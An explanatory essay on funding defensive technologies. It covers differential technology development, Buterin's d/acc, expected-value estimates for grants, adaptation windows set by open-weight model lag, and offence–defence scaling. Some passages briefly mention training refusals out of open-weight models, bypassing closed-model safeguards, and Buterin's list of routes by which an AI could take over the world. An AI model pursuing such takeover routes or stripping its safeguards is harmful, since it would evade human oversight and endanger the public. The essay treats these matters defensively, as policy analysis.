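# Funding defensive technologies against the risks of other technologies

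## What the strategy is and where it comes from

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption that now protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. Cryptographers have prepared by designing ciphers based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. A bank that switches to these ciphers protects its customers without anyone having to stop, slow or redesign quantum computers.

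The new ciphers are a defensive technology, which means they reduce the chance or size of harm from another technology without changing that technology. The strategy is to fund such defences deliberately, before a disaster creates demand for them. How well it works depends a good deal on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much the defender must spend to stop the attack. To adopt the new ciphers, the bank has to complete a tedious software migration. If the mathematics holds, an eavesdropper would need more computing power than anyone can buy to break them. Few defences favour the defender this much. Many also draw on dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both protection and attack. For example, a vaccine developer has to understand how a virus enters human cells, and so would somebody who wanted to make the virus worse.

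### Defensive, safety and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from other technologies: defensive, safety and substitute technologies. All three can reduce the risk from laboratory work on a dangerous virus. A vaccine is a defensive technology because it protects people from an escaped virus whatever the laboratory did. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, as when researchers work with a weakened strain that no longer causes serious disease. A substitute technology does the same job at lower risk. For example, some experiments can use a pseudovirus, a particle that carries the outer protein of the dangerous virus but cannot copy itself.

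The borders are soft. A scrubber washes sulphur dioxide out of a coal plant's flue gas and leaves the furnace and the fuel as they were, which makes it a defence. Someone who counts the chimney as part of the plant could call it a safety technology. The more useful thing for a funder to ask is who has to act. Safety technologies work only where the owner of the risky technology installs them, and substitutes only where users switch, while a vaccine protects people who have no say over the laboratory at all. (The scrubber is awkward by this test too, since the plant's owner has to fit it.)

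Sandbrink's group took its model case from climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission energy over more polluting technologies. Low-emission energy is a substitute for those technologies rather than a defence against their harms, so the best-known success of the general approach is not a success for defensive technologies in particular.

The group's claims for the approach are modest. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, renamed the idea, kept the three kinds and set two conditions for practical use: someone has to anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them once they appear, and someone has to be able to change the relative timing of technologies. It found both "sometimes viable". According to the 2022 working paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.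 If that is right, a funder does not need much foresight. Governments began to subsidise solar panels, for example, after coal had been burned on an industrial scale for well over a century. A later revision of the same working paper cautioned that the approach is one way to generate options, which people then have to weigh more broadly, and that it does not replace the wider governance of innovation.

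The idea goes by several names. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced the 2022 paper, they said they had also considered the names "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". They also saw some merit in classing methods and the design of institutions as technologies.

### How the idea developed

The practice is much older than any of these names. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Anders Sandberg, one of the 2022 co-authors, begins with the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed defensive warfare techniques and spread them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

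The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential, given the world's many independent powers and limited means of watching them. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. Governments can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and, potentially, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics first, and biological weapons as late as possible.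 In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many powers could obtain offensive versions, since a capability that many parties share is extremely hard to contain.

Bostrom did not expect defence to suffice in every case, and the idea has included coercion from the beginning. The same paper describes a world in which a destructive replicator is much easier to build than a reliable immune system against it, and the designs may already be on the internet. In that case, he wrote, the only option is to stop the underlying machine from spreading until countermeasures are ready, using force against unwilling states if persuasion fails.

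In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that timing can matter even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, because a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what setting. He also observes that researchers argue that the work will happen anyway almost only when they oppose funding cuts, and hardly ever turn down a grant because laboratories abroad will do the work. The online introduction *Differential technological development* collects these passages.

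The same introduction quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. If the world of 1800 had jumped straight to the technology of 1900, people would have lived far better during those hundred years, but in the long run the same things would have happened a century sooner. The argument depends on progress levelling off at some point, as Christiano expects, and it has little relevance for a government planning only for the next thirty years.

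The philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider readership in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He emphasised accelerating protective technologies, arguing that where preventing a risky technology is too difficult, research funders can still favour protective ones when they write funding calls and award grants. Funders now understand the strategy in much the same way.

### Buterin's d/acc

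Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) turned the principle into something more like a political programme. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the way to build it. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm, but he argues that direction matters as well as speed and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right direction. As evidence he points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and to solar panels, which improved because decades of worry about the climate moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Both cases support the claim that deliberate steering can work, but neither is strictly a defensive technology, because the Montreal Protocol is mainly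 a restriction and solar panels are a substitute for fossil fuels.

He calls the programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" variously for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He traces its core to the literature on differential technology development and recommends the 2022 Oxford paper. He sorts defences into four domains, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits. In the world of atoms, physical defence covers large things, and he rates resilient infrastructure above missile shields, citing the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine connected. Biological defence covers small things, through measures such as air filtering, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. He separates the two domains in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks where everyone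 can agree, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. Information defence is for cases where people often cannot agree, such as disputes over whether a post is misinformation. His favourite tool for this is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Buterin adds decentralisation to Bostrom's strategy for several reasons. He had seen too many plans for saving the world that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope for the best. That same month, OpenAI's board had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not explain its reasoning. Buterin also thinks better defence reduces the need for coercion. If vaccines arrive faster, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and if the internet is more secure, there is less reason to invade privacy to catch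 hackers. Finally, he argues from history that free and decentralised government survives more readily where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, while the open Eurasian steppe produced centralised and unfree government.

The historical reason is the weakest of these. A few cases picked for their terrain cannot show much, and medieval castles made defence easy for the lords who owned them but gave little freedom to anyone else. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, seems to recognise this problem, since he specifies that he wants defence like Switzerland's and not like that of feudal lords and castles. So it matters who can afford the defence as well as how easy defence is, which is presumably why he wants cheap and open tools. Balvi, a fund set up after an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, pays for defences against airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source.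 Buterin admits that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, so some of this work needs continuing outside money.

Buterin differs from Bostrom most clearly on surveillance. Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes regulation easier to enforce. In his 2023 essay, Buterin treats AI-assisted surveillance as one of the main dangers, because it could let a handful of people keep control of a whole country, perhaps permanently.

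### Delay, model safety and preparedness

Funding defences overlaps with three other strategies, and arguments about it often go wrong because people confuse the strategies. The closest is delaying dangerous technologies, the other half of Bostrom's proposal. A delay requires developers to consent or be compelled, whereas a defence usually doesn't, which is much of its appeal to philanthropists.

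Speeding up defence and slowing dangerous work are harder to separate when time is short. Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defence, found one criticism of his first essay the most compelling. People working on AI safety argued that if AI that matches people in general ability is three years off and superintelligence another three, nobody will finish the defences in time, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well. His first essay had offered only vague appeals on that point. In 2025 he still objected in general to slowing down, because delay forgoes large benefits and whoever cheats gets ahead, though he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. But he proposed two measures. The first is legal liability for harm that AI causes, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would push them to secure it. If that proved too weak,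 he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, through chips that stop working without regular authorisation from international bodies. He regards both as stopgaps that buy time for the defences.

Work on making AI models themselves safe falls under safety technology. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, can train it to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack and can monitor customers. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training the refusals away. Buterin expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. Five years is a rule of thumb, but any such lag limits how long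 safeguards held by a few developers can protect everyone else. People who fund defences therefore plan for a world in which somebody has a dangerous capability and misuses it. Jamie Bernardi and co-authors call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a technology while taking its capabilities and spread as given. Buterin similarly asks how an AI would take over the world. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and he assigns a kind of defence to each route.

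General disaster preparedness aims more broadly at resilience, a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from any cause. Grain stores help after a volcanic eruption or a war, whereas a quantum-proof cipher helps with neither. In 2002 Bostrom put quarantine rehearsals, civil defence and antidote stockpiles under programmes against specific risks, in a separate section from differential development, though vaccines and drugs plainly belong to both. The distinction is even less clear in d/acc, which counts tools for living without long supply chains, and even self-sufficient settlements on other planets, as defences. Air filtration in buildings also fits both categories, because it slows the spread of ordinary influenza every winter and would slow an engineered virus too.

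### When a technology counts as defensive

An anti-missile interceptor has a rocket motor and a guidance system, like the missiles it is built to stop, and the engineers who build it learn things that help with building offensive missiles. An interceptor can also make war more likely, even if it works exactly as designed and only stops missiles. A government that trusts its missile shield has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to strike first, while a rival that sees the shield going up has a reason to attack before it is finished.

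Other defences raise the same difficulty. Encryption guards hospital records and criminals' files equally well. Methods that stop users from tricking an AI model into breaking its rules protect the public when the rules forbid help with weapons. They would also protect a dictator's censorship system from citizens trying to get around it. Defences mostly preserve existing conditions, so whether they do good depends on what those conditions are.

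Buterin concedes much of this. He writes that some technologies fall on both sides, and that the same technology may play different roles at different times. He compares "defence" with "freedom", a principle people keep even though they dispute exactly what it covers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a funder has to decide on particular grants, and many of those are borderline. Bostrom classed developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral, but he made an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible", which requires judging the technology's owner rather than the technology. His own list shows how much such judgements depend on a view of the other risks. He wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could shorten the period in which people had nanotechnological weapons and no defence against them. Someone who fears superintelligence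 more than nanotechnology would put it on the opposite list.

For funding decisions, "defensive" works better as a description of how a device is used than of the device itself. For example, an interceptor battery around one city can clearly be defensive if the government controlling it does not intend a first strike. A funder who calls the battery defensive should be able to name the attack it stops and the people who will control it.

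## Estimating what a defence is worth and when it must be ready

A funder choosing between grants needs to estimate roughly how much harm each defence would prevent and when it would be too late to help. Both estimates depend on how the harm would come about.

### From a capability to a loss

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm from AI into five steps. The first three are the development of a capability, its diffusion to various users, and its use in a way that could do damage. If that use leads to a first harmful event, the event is the fourth step, the initial harm, and the losses that follow from it are the fifth, the impact. The chain covers accidents as well as attacks.

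The running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into confidential files. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn to defeat it, and people could die as a result.

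Restrictions on what developers build or release act on the first two steps. The other three steps are where adaptation comes in:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can threaten punishment.
- Defence lowers the chance that the messages work once the criminal has sent them. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and give very few people access to the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
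- Remedy limits the losses after a break-in. The company can keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a buyer. Governments can make it less attractive for engineers to go and work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

Bernardi's group uses "defence" for only the middle of the three steps, but a defensive technology can act at any of them. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the same framework, uses the example of a financial scam, in which spam filters are a defence and insurance or compensation for victims is a remedy. Compensation moves the loss from the victim to an insurer or a taxpayer, who can bear it more easily, but the criminal still has the money. A funder adding up prevented losses therefore shouldn't count a dollar of compensation as equal to a dollar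 saved by a spam filter.

The framework is for thinking of options, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how likely their example threats are or how good the measures are. But we can also use the chain to break down a loss. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year, and halving any of these three numbers halves it. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that succeed, and remedy reduces the cost of each success.

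The group advises choosing one use, harm or impact first and filling in the other steps around it. This choice can change the estimate of a defence's worth. A phishing filter might stop half of all phishing losses but only a tenth of the losses from break-ins generally, because dishonest employees and unpatched software also let intruders in. Both figures can be correct, and grant applicants will tend to quote the larger one.

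### A basic estimate

A simple estimate of what a grant for a defence is worth multiplies four things:

**value = annual expected loss × share prevented × years brought forward × chance the project succeeds**

The annual expected loss is the yearly chance of the disaster times the damage it would do. The share prevented is the fraction of that loss the defence would remove in practice, allowing for people who never install it. The third input is how much sooner the funding makes the defence available, since most useful defences would eventually arrive without this funder. If a company would have built the same product a year later, the grant adds one year of protection, however good the product is.

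Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 2% chance each year of doing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A defence that stops half of this saves $500 million a year. If a grant would bring the defence into use three years sooner, a successful project would save an extra $1.5 billion. With a 20% chance of success, the expected saving is $300 million, or three dollars for each dollar of a $100 million grant.

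An average like this doesn't show how rarely the grant would avert a disaster. The attack has only about a 6% chance of happening during those three years, the project has a one-in-five chance of working, and the defence has a one-in-two chance of stopping the attack. Together, these give the grant about a 0.6% chance of averting a disaster, or one in 170. Because the funder will almost certainly have no averted disaster to point to, it makes little sense to judge such a grant by whether it visibly prevented anything, and the quality of the estimate matters a great deal.

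The inputs are multiplied together, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the result by 10%, but some estimates are likely to be further off than others. The table varies one input at a time across values a reasonable person might choose, again only as an illustration.

| Input | Central figure | Low figure and resulting value | High figure and resulting value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of the attack | 2% | 0.2%: $30m | 5%: $750m |
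| Years brought forward | 3 | 0.5: $50m | 6: $600m |
| Chance the project succeeds | 20% | 5%: $75m | 40%: $600m |
| Damage from one attack | $50bn | $20bn: $120m | $150bn: $900m |
| Share prevented | 50% | 20%: $120m | 80%: $480m |

The yearly chance of the attack affects the result most. If such an attack has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate that chance, and informed people can easily disagree by a factor of ten. The share of the loss that the defence prevents matters less, because a defence that already stops half the loss can at most double its value by becoming perfect. How many years sooner the funding would make the defence ready is probably the input most worth investigating, since a funder can narrow the estimate fairly easily by finding out who else is working on the problem and when they expect to finish.

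In the example, any single input could fall to a third of its central figure before the grant stopped being worth its cost. Smaller errors in several inputs can also erase this margin. If the funder has overestimated three of them by half, the true value is about $89 million, which is less than the grant. Applicants often supply the inputs, so the funder should expect mild optimism in all of them.

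The formula has no term for the cost of using the defence. Suppose the defence costs its users $400 million a year to run. Then each year of earlier protection yields a net $100 million rather than $500 million, and the value of the grant falls from $300 million to $60 million. Some defences also have everyday benefits that can offset such costs. For example, air cleaning in buildings can reduce influenza, and a funder can estimate that benefit from ordinary winters without guessing at the chance of a disaster.

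### When defences multiply and when they fail together

How much a defence prevents also depends on what other defences are in place. Suppose two defences fail independently and each stops half of the attacks that reach it. The first lets through 50% of the attacks and the second stops half of those, so 25% of the risk remains.

The second defence therefore saves less money than the first. In the example with an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the first saves $500 million and the second $250 million. With the other inputs unchanged, a grant for the second is worth $150 million, which is still more than its $100 million cost, but a grant for a similar third defence is worth only $75 million. If two funders each valued their own defence as if the other didn't exist, their estimated savings would add up to the whole loss, even though a quarter of it would remain.

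Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), applied the same arithmetic to the largest risks. They describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover. (Resilience in this sense is narrower than a society's general capacity to cope with harm.) They write the chance of extinction from a given risk as

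**p = c × g × e**

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents recovery. With made-up values of 10%, 20% and 5%, p is 0.1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p. Cutting e from 5% to 2.5% reduces p as much as cutting c from 10% to 5%, although it looks like a smaller change. They therefore advise funders to compare how many times they could halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points they could remove. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100%, because a catastrophic impact would almost certainly be global and there is little anyone could do to change that. Money is therefore better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand, or on securing food supplies for afterwards.

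They conclude that it is usually best to spend substantially on all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This tends to hold only when the total budget is fairly large. A government can spread its money across the layers, but a foundation with one grant to make may do better to put it all into whichever layer others have neglected.

Each probability in the equation is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the product is correct by definition, whether or not the layers are independent. The mistake is to measure each layer separately, under normal conditions, and multiply those figures. If two layers each fail half the time, the chance that both fail is 25% + 25% × r, where r is the correlation between their failures. That chance is 25% with no correlation, 37.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 50% if the layers always fail together, in which case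 the second layer adds nothing.

Layers of defence can fail together when they rely on the same sign of an attack. Suppose a company filters emails for clumsy wording to stop spear phishing, and trains its staff to look for it too. Both layers work well against careless criminals but fail when an AI model writes fluent messages. Requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files would probably still help, because that doesn't depend on how the message reads. A weaker independent layer can be worth more than a stronger one that duplicates existing defences. If the first layer stops half of all attacks, adding an independent layer that also stops half leaves 25% of the risk, while adding one that stops 70%, including everything the first layer already stops, leaves 30%.

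Layers can also fail together because of an outside event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the airport was too congested to take the normal precaution of keeping taxiing planes off the runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that regional wars can weaken many defences at once, even if they stay regional, by making governments less willing to cooperate. On a smaller scale, they warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

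Sometimes one layer directly harms another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the spread of the disease, but they may also slow research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors left interactions like this out of their calculation, so their advice to fund all three layers is little help in choosing which defences to combine.

### The deadline

Getting a defence earlier is valuable only if the danger exists during the years gained. Society is exposed from the day a dangerous capability becomes widely available until the day the defence is in use. Suppose a grant would bring a defence into use in two years instead of five, but the capability will not become widely available for four years. The grant then removes one year of exposure instead of three, and in the running example its value falls from $300 million to $100 million, which just covers the cost.

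AI capabilities spread regularly enough that we can say something about when defences will be needed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how much performance a given amount of money buys when training an AI model. The same performance costs less over time because computing power gets cheaper and better algorithms get more performance out of it.

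Their best-documented case is image recognition. The computing power that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms also halved the computing needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, every nine months. Together these rates imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy should fall about 13-fold in two years and 160-fold in four. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. There is less evidence for language models, but it also suggests that costs are falling. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

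More and more people can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because they let the biggest spenders train even better models. The leading developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones. The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to almost anyone. According to Pilz and colleagues, society's ability to limit the harm depends on the length of this window. The window is only useful if somebody notices the capability at the start, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who don't test thoroughly may not discover what a model can do until it is already in wide use.

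Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) builds a strategy on this interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Toner, who works on AI policy, was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She separates policies aimed at frontier models from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models need huge computing clusters, which governments can plausibly watch, but the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, so the authorities would have to watch ever smaller projects. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a big enough plot of land a suspect.

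Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of new capabilities, which makes the buffer end later, and better forecasting and testing let defenders start earlier. If a defence would otherwise arrive late, delaying the spread of the capability by a month removes as much exposure as finishing the defence a month sooner. Delay helps every unfinished defence at once, but it also holds back beneficial uses.

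Open-weight models shorten the window considerably, because once someone has published a capable model, nobody else has to pay to train one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient towards open models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

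A slightly later figure is similar. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page that uses a different index, reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of both.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four months about seven or eight. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about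 seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

None of these figures directly measures the adaptation window for a particular danger. The window opens when a developer first has the capability, perhaps months before release. It closes when almost anyone can use the capability, which may be some time after publication if the model needs expensive hardware. Toner thinks a capability that first needs a world-class cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. But anyone who can bypass a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one. It seems reasonable to plan for a window of several months to two years, but risky to count on the upper end.

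Whether that is enough time depends on the defence. Suppose, again as an illustration, that developers need one month to write and test a software patch and that most users install it within another two. If the developers start on the first day of a four-month window, most users are protected a month before it closes. If they take two months to notice the problem, most users are protected a month too late. Suppose also that refitting buildings with better air cleaning takes four years, including writing standards, raising money and finding contractors. Starting on the first day of the window leaves people exposed for 44 months after it closes. Doubling the window to eight months reduces this only to 40 months, whereas keeping the four-month window but starting two years before the capability appears reduces it to 20.

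The exact length of the lag matters a lot for fast defences, such as patching, and hardly at all for slow ones, such as building work. Funders of patching should follow Epoch's estimates closely, but funders of building work should start now if the work is worth doing at all, whether the lag is four months or eight. Cryptographers likewise started early on quantum-proof ciphers.

Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't like society's chances. There may also be no window at all for some capabilities, because someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. (The same worry led Buterin to propose ways of slowing AI down.)

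### The objection that nobody can foresee what will matter

Funders who start a slow defence early must choose it before the danger is clear. The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the social control of technology, is that a technology is easiest to steer while it is young, before people know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change.

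The dilemma is somewhat less severe for defences than for other ways of steering technology, because a defence doesn't require anyone to change the entrenched technology. A late defence can still do a lot of good if the harm builds up gradually. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. AI Resilience attributes the fall partly to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But decades of avoidable deaths came first, and with an engineered pandemic a single failure might cause a catastrophe.

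More seriously, a funder may pick a technology that makes things worse. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is sympathetic to the strategy but doubts whether the category of defensive technology is defined well enough to be useful. He reports that well-informed people tell him brain–computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, because they might help people keep up with superhuman AI, while others say they are "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds. People also disagree about geoengineering. Some see it as protection against climate change, whereas Bostrom has warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

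Nielsen admits that all this makes it tempting to give up on long-range foresight and deal with problems as they become imminent, which works well for some problems. After the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Waiting is reasonable when early failures are small and visible and the remedy is quick, but it is a poor policy when a defence takes four years to install and the capability it guards against spreads in months.

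He thinks the judgement is often reasonably clear for current technologies, and he gives fire-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples of work that reduces risk. The first is less clear than he suggests, since builders used asbestos for decades because it resists fire, and it had a harmful side effect they didn't foresee. But people were right that buildings burn and that asbestos would slow the flames.

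A funder needs much less foresight than the objection implies. In the running example, the grant covers its cost if the yearly chance of the attack is at least about 0.7%, so the funder doesn't have to know whether the chance is 1% or 5%. Equally, the funder could be wrong about the threat two times out of three and still break even, provided that wrong guesses only waste money.

Sometimes the evidence is already available. Because leading developers usually reach a capability first, tests on their models show what others will probably be able to do later. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Bernardi and colleagues mention that DARPA and ARPA-H, two American government research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation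 of AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Neither judgement required predicting the technology of 2050, and both meet the modest condition on foresight that Sandbrink and colleagues set.

This reply is much weaker when a wrong guess does active harm. If the supposed defence has a 60% chance of preventing $300 million of losses and a 40% chance of causing losses of the same size, its expected value is $60 million, so the $100 million grant has an expected loss of $40 million. Nielsen recommends that funders regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work reduces risk, and get independent assessments from people with different views. If a $10 million study could show in advance whether this defence would prevent losses or cause them, the funder would make the grant only in the good case, and the expected gain after all costs would be $110 million. A real study would be less reliable, and for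 something like brain–computer interfaces it might reduce the uncertainty very little.

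## Testing whether a defence holds as attackers grow stronger

A defence that stops half of today's attacks may stop far fewer, or far more, once attackers and defenders both improve. Funders therefore need a way to predict which defences will hold up.

### What happens when both sides invest more

People often express the offence–defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that a single ratio only works if it holds at every scale, so that $6 million would also beat $2 million. Often it doesn't. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as valuable. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently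 in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the ratio with a contest success function, a formula for the success S that an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D:

**expected S = F(A, D)**

We can then keep the two investments in the same proportion, raise both, and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a ground invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker packs troops as densely as possible into a few points. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. In the model, if each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four,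 the number falls to 0.8, and with five nobody gets through, because the defender is now strong enough everywhere. Growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can exploit the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number is 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9.

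The attacker is left with nine usable flaws in both cases, but the two situations are very different. When p is 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has closed only one of them, so the defender's work has achieved almost nothing. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, and the model supports his argument at low levels of effort. When p is 0.9, the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender has already closed 81 of them. As a programme moved from 0.1 to 0.9, successful attacks would increase until p reached 0.5, and a funder who watched only that number could not tell the programme from one that was failing.

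Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any point must stop attacks there, and the attacker's overall success must depend on getting through somewhere. At low levels of spending there must be gaps worth attacking, and at some higher level the defender must be able to protect every point fully. This last condition is the hardest to meet. They doubt that missile defence meets it, because interceptors would get in each other's way, but they think swarms of defensive drones might, since drones can hover and coordinate.

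This kind of analysis suits growth in things that already exist. A new kind of weapon brings new tactics, which both sides learn by trial and error. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that attempts to forecast the effects of new weapons have often failed. Before the First World War, most analysts missed how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence.

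### Where the simple model breaks down

The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If AI tools helped programmers write ten times as much code of the same quality, there would be 1,000 flaws instead of 100. Even with p at 0.9, an attacker could exploit 90 of them. To get back to 9, both sides would have to find just over 99% of the flaws.

The model also assumes that finding a flaw closes it, but many people install fixes late or never. Suppose 30% of machines never receive them. On those machines the attacker can use every flaw he knows about, including those the defender has found. The table shows, again as an illustration, how many flaws an attacker could use on the average machine.

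| Share of flaws each side finds | 100 flaws, all machines patched | 100 flaws, 30% of machines unpatched | 1,000 flaws, all machines patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 250 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 | 10 |

With 30% of machines unpatched, the defender's late advantage almost disappears. The number peaks at about 36 and would fall only to 30 even if both sides found every flaw. Past that point, spending on installing fixes does far more good than spending on finding more flaws.

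Attackers and defenders rarely spend the same amount. If the attacker finds 90% of a program's flaws and the defender independently finds and fixes 50%, the attacker can exploit 45% of them. If the figures are swapped, the attacker can exploit 5%. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings will usually be closer to the first case, at least if an intelligence agency is looking for flaws in it.

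Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do. Unlike correlation between two layers of defence, correlation between the attacker's search and the defender's helps the defender. If the correlation between the two searches were 0.5, the number of exploitable flaws at p = 0.5 would fall from 25 to 12.5.

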